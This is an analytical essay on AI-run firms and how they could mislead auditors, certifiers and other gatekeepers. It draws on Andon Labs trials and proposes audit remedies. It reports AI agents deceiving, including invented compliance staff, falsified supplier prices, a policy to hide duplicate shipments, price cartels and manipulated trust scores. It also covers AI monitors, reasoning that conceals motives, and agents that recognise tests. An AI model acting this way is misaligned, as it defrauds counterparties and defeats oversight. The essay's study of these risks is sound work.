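An AI-run firm is one in which AI agents make most operating decisions, regardless of who legally owns it. The few known ones run vending machines, a gift shop, a café and some radio stations, and nobody has documented one deceiving an auditor, rating agency or certifier. The reasons to expect trouble are how AI agents have behaved in trials and how firms run by people have got past weak checks.

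### Trials of AI-run businesses

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson founded in 2023, has run most of the trials. Its first, *Vending-Bench* (2025), is a simulation in which an AI agent manages a vending machine. The agent emails wholesalers, researches products, checks its cash and directs a second agent that stands in for the person who fills the machine. Software simulates the suppliers and customers.

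Every model failed the test when it came out in late 2024, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, an article on the French site Developpez. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, emailed the FBI to report a financial cybercrime that hadn't happened in the simulation. By May 2025, Claude Opus 4 was scoring above the human baseline.

Real customers were harder to handle. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 experiment with Andon Labs in which a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The agent claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that better models and tools later made the shop profitable, although people could still manipulate the agent.

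In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a gift shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock and hired the staff. After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. One employee told The New York Times that she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things.

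People still do much of the legal work. Andon Labs helped with the shop's lease and permits, and it formally employs the staff, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). The agent at its Stockholm café has done more of this work itself, arranging contracts for electricity and internet and obtaining permits for food handling and outdoor seating, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Fortune (2026) reports that each business has a lead agent that acts as chief executive, with others under it for purchasing, customers and logistics.

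Since September 2026 Andon Labs has offered this set-up to outsiders as Pion, a platform whose agents have email, a phone, a browser and access to a bank account. Pion has a waiting list, and the Russian technology site iXBT reported that the businesses already running on it were still losing money.

AI-run firms are therefore real but tiny, mostly unprofitable, and dependent on people to sign leases and employ staff. They are unlikely to stay that weak. In the current version of the simulation, each model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make money. xAI's Grok 4.3 finished with an average of $35 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Researchers have also made the tests more like running a company. *AutoVend* (2026) gives one agent 20 vending machines and a shared warehouse, and *CoffeeBench* (2026) has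 separate agents run the farmers, roasters and retailers of a coffee trade.

### What the agents made up

One of Andon Labs' vending machine agents invented the kind of internal control that a certifier looks for. When Petersson asked who made sure prices were fair to everyone, the agent, which ran on a small OpenAI model, described a pricing team with a compliance officer and claimed that the process was "documented and audited regularly". None of this existed. Petersson then asked for names, and the agent gave four after noting in its reasoning that it had none. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that practically all the deception the company saw that year involved an agent inventing something to please a customer.

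In later simulations, agents made false claims for financial gain. To get a low price from a new supplier, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its former distributor's prices. In another run, it claimed to pay $1.00 for sodas that cost it $1.35, and the new supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had deliberately made the figure up.

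Other models misbehaved in other ways. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote itself a note that made it a policy to hide duplicate shipments.

The closest real case to false evidence in an approval involves a Stockholm café's AI agent. It applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen (Andon Labs, quoted in Willison 2026). The police, who are a public authority rather than a private gatekeeper, sent the application back for revision. Nothing suggests that the agent meant to mislead them. The form called for a drawing, so it produced one. An official who only checked that a drawing was attached would have accepted it.

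These trials are limited evidence about real firms. Most of the misconduct took place in a simulation with no law or lasting customers, where the agents were told to make as much money as possible. The invented pricing team appeared in an office where people tried to trick the agents several times a day. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* rightly warns that a simulated result does not prove a model would act the same way in a live business. The trials do show that current models can produce false business records without anyone asking them to.

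### Consistent documents become cheap

Auditors often check documents against one another. A real sale should leave an order, a delivery note, an invoice and a payment record, with matching quantities and dates. Someone who invents 10,000 sales needs 40,000 consistent documents, and the work of forging them used to be a safeguard. An AI agent can write the whole set for very little money.

Opus 5.5's price list is a small example of the difficulty. Every price on it was between 78% and 80% of the real one, so the relative prices of cola, water and crisps stayed normal. A supplier who checked whether the list made sense would have found nothing wrong. Only the earlier distributor's own records could have shown that the prices were false.

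The remedy is to ask someone outside the client's control, which is how Wirecard's missing cash came to light. But an AI-run firm with its own phone lines and email accounts might also impersonate the outsider. Wirecard needed real people in Dubai, Singapore and Manila to vouch for its business, whereas AI agents could answer an auditor's calls to a hundred sham customers. The auditor therefore needs a source that exists independently of the firm, such as a bank, a tax office or a customer whose premises the auditor can visit. Counting the stock in the warehouse also works.

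### Many attempts become affordable

A firm that wants to try several gatekeepers has to pay each one a fee and prepare a file for each. AI agents reduce the cost of preparing the files to almost nothing. The firm still has to pay the fees, but they are small for some approvals.

Suppose each gatekeeper has a 30% chance of wrongly passing an unsound firm. If gatekeepers judge independently, the chance that five in a row refuse the firm is 0.7^5, or 17%, so it has an 83% chance of at least one approval. If one firm in ten is unsound and gatekeepers pass every sound one, 3.2% of approved firms are unsound when each firm gets one try. With five tries, the share rises to 8.5%, close to the 10% that buyers would face with no check.

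Gatekeepers rarely judge independently, because they read the same file and apply the same standard. If the file has a hole that any accountant would notice, they all refuse. The simplest model is that all five give a single shared verdict in some cases and judge independently in the rest. The share of cases with a shared verdict is then the correlation between any two of them.

| Correlation between gatekeepers | At least one of five gives a false pass | Two gatekeepers both give a false pass |
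|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 20% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |

Correlation makes shopping around less useful to the firm, but it also makes a second approval less useful to a buyer who asks for two, as the last column shows.

The figures in the middle column assume that the firm learns nothing from a refusal, but a gatekeeper usually explains what was wrong, and an AI agent can rewrite the file overnight. If the chance of a false pass rises from 30% on the first try to 40%, 50%, 60% and then 70% as the file improves, the firm has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five independent tries.

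A public register of attempts would expose the pattern. Suppose sound firms pass 95% of the time, unsound ones 30% of the time, and one firm in ten is unsound. A buyer who can see how often gatekeepers refused a firm before one approved it learns a great deal:

| Refusals before the approval | Chance that the approved firm is unsound |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| One | 33% |
| Two | 87% |

The table counts each refusal as new evidence against a firm. This is too harsh on a sound firm whose unusual business every gatekeeper misreads in the same way. A firm should be able to add an explanation of each refusal to the register.

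A firm can get round a register in two ways. Its owner can close it and apply again under a new name, so the register would have to record who controls the firm and perhaps which agents run it. The second way is harder to block. The firm can test and revise its file in private until it passes, then apply once and show a clean record. Underwriters did this before 2008 with the rating agencies' own software. If gatekeepers come to rely on AI models that anyone can rent, every applicant will be able to do nearly the same. No register records these private tests, so a gatekeeper has to base part of its verdict on facts that the firm cannot test in advance, such as what the gatekeeper finds when it visits on a day of its choosing.

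### Firms adapt to whatever the test rewards

Measures of success distorted the agents' behaviour even in the office trials. A customer asked one vending machine agent to put a trust score and a business score in every message. The agent began giving high scores to people who were exploiting it, and it sold one of them $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, which it then let him pay out of the credit. When it finally warned Andon Labs that it might go bankrupt, its report listed trust ratings of 9 and 10 among the results. Andon Labs judged that the agent cared far more about the scores than about profit.

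Firms run by people also exploit these checks, as ISO-certified firms did when they crammed for their audits. An AI-run firm could do it more thoroughly, because its agents can read the whole standard, every published inspection report and the firm's own past verdicts, then adjust the work daily. If auditors checked whether complaint files were closed within 30 days, the agents would close them by day 29, whether or not they understood that the customers were still unhappy.

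AI developers also adapt to tests, which can be good. Andon Labs' simulations revealed price-fixing and deception in models from Claude Opus 4.6 on. Anthropic took the findings into account when it trained Opus 4.8, which deceived less, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion*. But Opus 5 invented supplier bids and proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against rival agents. Opus 5.5 then considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, but it still lied to suppliers. The post doesn't explain the change, but a buyer who had asked only about cartels would have thought the problem was solved.

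Firms' adaptation to a check is less harmful when the check measures results instead of procedures, because the easiest way to score well on a good measure of pollution is to pollute less. An unannounced repeat of the test, like the back-checks in Gujarat, can catch a firm that behaves well only for the inspector. It would fail if the firm's agents could recognise the repeat as a test, as the software in Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests.

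### The same models on both sides

An AI model that an auditor uses to read a client's files may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote them. Suppose an agent that keeps a firm's books misapplies the rule on when a company may book a whole fee as revenue, a question that also arose at Wirecard. The auditor's model may make the same mistake if it was trained on much the same text, without any deception on either side. A popular model with this fault would affect every client of every audit firm that uses it, whereas an audit partner who misreads a rule affects only his or her own clients.

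Buyers would also trust agreement between auditors too much, as investors did before 2008 when two agencies rated the same security AAA. If two audit firms use the same model, their agreement could be equally uninformative.

None of the trials measured how often an agent and the model that checks it make the same mistake, so we don't know which row of the table above applies. Auditors could find out with little effort by planting known errors in a set of accounts, counting how many the model misses, and seeing whether a different developer's model misses the same ones. A second model helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Auditors can also use a bank's reply or a physical count, neither of which depends on a model's reading of the file.

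### Fewer people to notice

Employees' tips exposed more than a fifth of the frauds in the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2026 survey, and an AI-run firm would have few employees to report fraud.

If each employee independently had a 5% chance of noticing a fraud and reporting it, a firm with 40 employees would have an 87% chance of at least one report, and a firm with three would have a 14% chance. This overstates the advantage of large firms, because colleagues often notice the same thing and stay silent for the same reason. It also leaves out that many of the frauds in the survey were thefts by employees, and a firm with fewer employees has fewer potential thieves.

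Such a firm would lose people who notice things that never reach a log. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, the agent ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove, then suggested using the high-speed oven, and the baristas had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. But the remaining staff answer to the agent, and they may depend on it to do their jobs. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, an employee at the San Francisco shop could not accept payment while the agent was offline, because nobody had authorised it. Someone in that position may see too little of the business to recognise fraud.

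Customers, suppliers and rivals still send tips, and an AI-run firm deals with many of them. Few firms would voluntarily tell them how to reach a person outside the firm, so a gatekeeper or regulator could require it.

### Selection without intent

A market of AI-run firms could fill up with bad firms that have good records, even if nobody planned to deceive anyone. Suppose an investor sets up 100 small firms, each with different instructions for its agents. The firms need a certificate to win customers, so those that fail the audit close, and the investor copies the instructions of those that pass, perhaps without ever asking why they passed. Some will have passed because they ran their business well, and others because their agents happen to write excellent records.

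Which firms survive can depend on whether auditors check a firm's records or its work. Suppose half the firms in a market do sound work but keep patchy records, while the other half cut corners but keep perfect records. Each year auditors check the records, and firms that fail leave the market. If 80% of the sound firms and 95% of the corner-cutters pass each audit, 33% of the sound firms and 77% of the corner-cutters remain after five years, so the corner-cutters make up 70% of the market. If auditors instead check the work, and pass 95% of the sound firms and 60% of the corner-cutters, the corner-cutters make up 9% of the market after five years.

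The argument extends Meyer and Rowan's, that looking proper improves an organisation's odds of survival whether or not it improves the work. DiMaggio and Powell add that uncertain firms copy others. Levine and Toffel found that companies with ISO 9001 certificates were much less likely to go out of business, which fits the argument, although those companies may simply have been better managed. AI would make the copying faster and more exact, because software instructions can be copied perfectly, while a well-run company's habits take time to reproduce.

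Markets may also reward honest firms. Strong firms sometimes want a strict judge who will set them apart, as the better insurers did when a new rating agency entered their market. There is a little evidence for this in the simulations. GPT-6 Astra earned the most, $15,515 on average, and Andon Labs never saw it lie. Opus 5.5 lied to its suppliers and earned only $9,235, but GPT-6 Sol also lied and came second with $14,428. These are too few models to prove much, though Astra's result suggests that a capable agent doesn't need to lie to do well.

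Competition favours honest firms only where customers eventually learn the truth. Customers notice if a café's food is bad, but they can't see whether a software supplier tests its backups, so competition among suppliers may reward only the certificate.

### Where an AI-run firm would be easier to check

Wirecard's executives discussed the business in meetings without keeping a formal record. An AI agent leaves a record of every email, payment and instruction, and often of the reasoning behind it. Andon Labs could tell a lie from a memory error because it could see what information the model had when it wrote.

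The firm normally holds the logs and could edit them, so an outsider would need to store a copy as the agents work. Andon Labs also concedes that the written reasoning of a more capable model might conceal its real motives. The logs are also so long that no human auditor will read them in full, so other AI models have to. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that simulating one year of a single vending machine takes many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process.

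Andon Labs already uses AI to audit a business run by AI. In 2025 some of its AI monitors watched the vending machine agents in real time, but each saw only a short stretch of messages and often couldn't tell whether a claim was true. A reasoning model also periodically read the full history in long, overlapping sections. However, Andon Labs is auditing its own operation and has published no figure for how much the monitors miss.

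AI could also let auditors check every transaction instead of a sample. If 50 of a firm's 10,000 invoices are false, an auditor who examines 60 at random has a 26% chance of picking at least one of them. Software that examines all 10,000 will still find the false ones only if it compares them with records the firm did not write, because the firm can invent delivery notes to match. Full checks are more promising for catching reports copied from a template. Accountants who review other firms' SOC 2 reports often check about five, but a model could read every report an accounting firm has signed and flag identical passages, at least until someone rewords them.

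Another advantage is that an inspector could give a hundred copies of an agent the same doubtful invoice and see what each one does, which is impossible with a human finance director. A simulated year of business cost Andon Labs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of ten, six runs have a 47% chance of showing it. Forty-four runs raise the chance to 99% and would cost about $4,600 with GPT-6 Sol. The test has to be realistic enough that the agent behaves as it normally would.

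Agents might also report misconduct in place of some of the missing employees, but the evidence so far is mixed. *We let AI agents break the rules on Black Friday* (Dumey, 2026) describes a simulation by an employee of a technology company in which one agent stole a television and another called the police. Most of the agents broke no rules.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a July 2026 game in which AI agents ran neighbouring vending machines and had the email address of their "management". GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for no less than $2.15, then undercut them at $2.14. Opus 5 declined to report the undercutting because it considered it competition, not fraud. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol complained to management and demanded that Opus be fined or disqualified. Management told every agent that it might or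 might not act, and it never did.

So agents do report, but a report may be a mistake, like the email to the FBI, or an attempt to harm a competitor. Reports that take no effort to write could also overwhelm the people who read them. If one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, and agents flag 90% of the frauds and 1% of the honest transactions, only about 8% of the flagged transactions are fraudulent. Someone outside the firm would have to separate the frauds from the false alarms, and the owner could still replace an agent that reported too often.

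### Matching remedies to routes

Nobody has tested the remedies below on an AI-run firm. The cases support some of them much better than others.

| Route | Remedy | Support from the cases | What is untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, consistent documents | Ask the bank or customers directly and count the stock | Strong: the Philippine banks exposed Wirecard's forged papers | Whether agents could pose as the customers |
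| Many attempts | Assign the gatekeeper and register every refusal | Good for assignment (Gujarat, Italy); none for a register | Whether a register could follow owners from firm to firm |
| Adapting to the test | Measure results and repeat some checks unannounced | Strong: false passes in Gujarat fell from about 34% to 8% | Whether agents would recognise the repeat |
| Same models on both sides | Use evidence that no model produced, and plant errors to measure what models miss | Indirect: two matching AAA ratings reassured investors wrongly | How strongly models' errors correlate in audits |
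| Fewer employees | Give customers and suppliers a contact outside the firm, and store logs outside it | Moderate for tips; none for logs | Who would read the logs and act on them |

In Gujarat, a package of reforms reduced false passes, and pollution fell because the regulator could cut off a plant's power. An AI-run firm may have no plant, but it depends in the same way on its bank account and the AI models that run it. A bank could close the account and a developer could cut off access to the models, but no regulator has tried to use either step as a penalty for a false pass.

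Willison objects to experiments that take up the time of people who never agreed to take part, and he wants a person to approve any action that affects others. If that person also had to sign every document sent to a gatekeeper, there would be someone to hold responsible. But a person who signed hundreds of documents a day would soon stop reading them, as buyers of SOC 2 reports apparently have stopped reading those.

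In a cheap first test, one accounting firm could audit the San Francisco shop from the files its agent supplies, while a second counted the stock, called the bank and phoned a few customers. Comparing the results would give the first direct measurement of how far an AI-run firm's records differ from its actual business.
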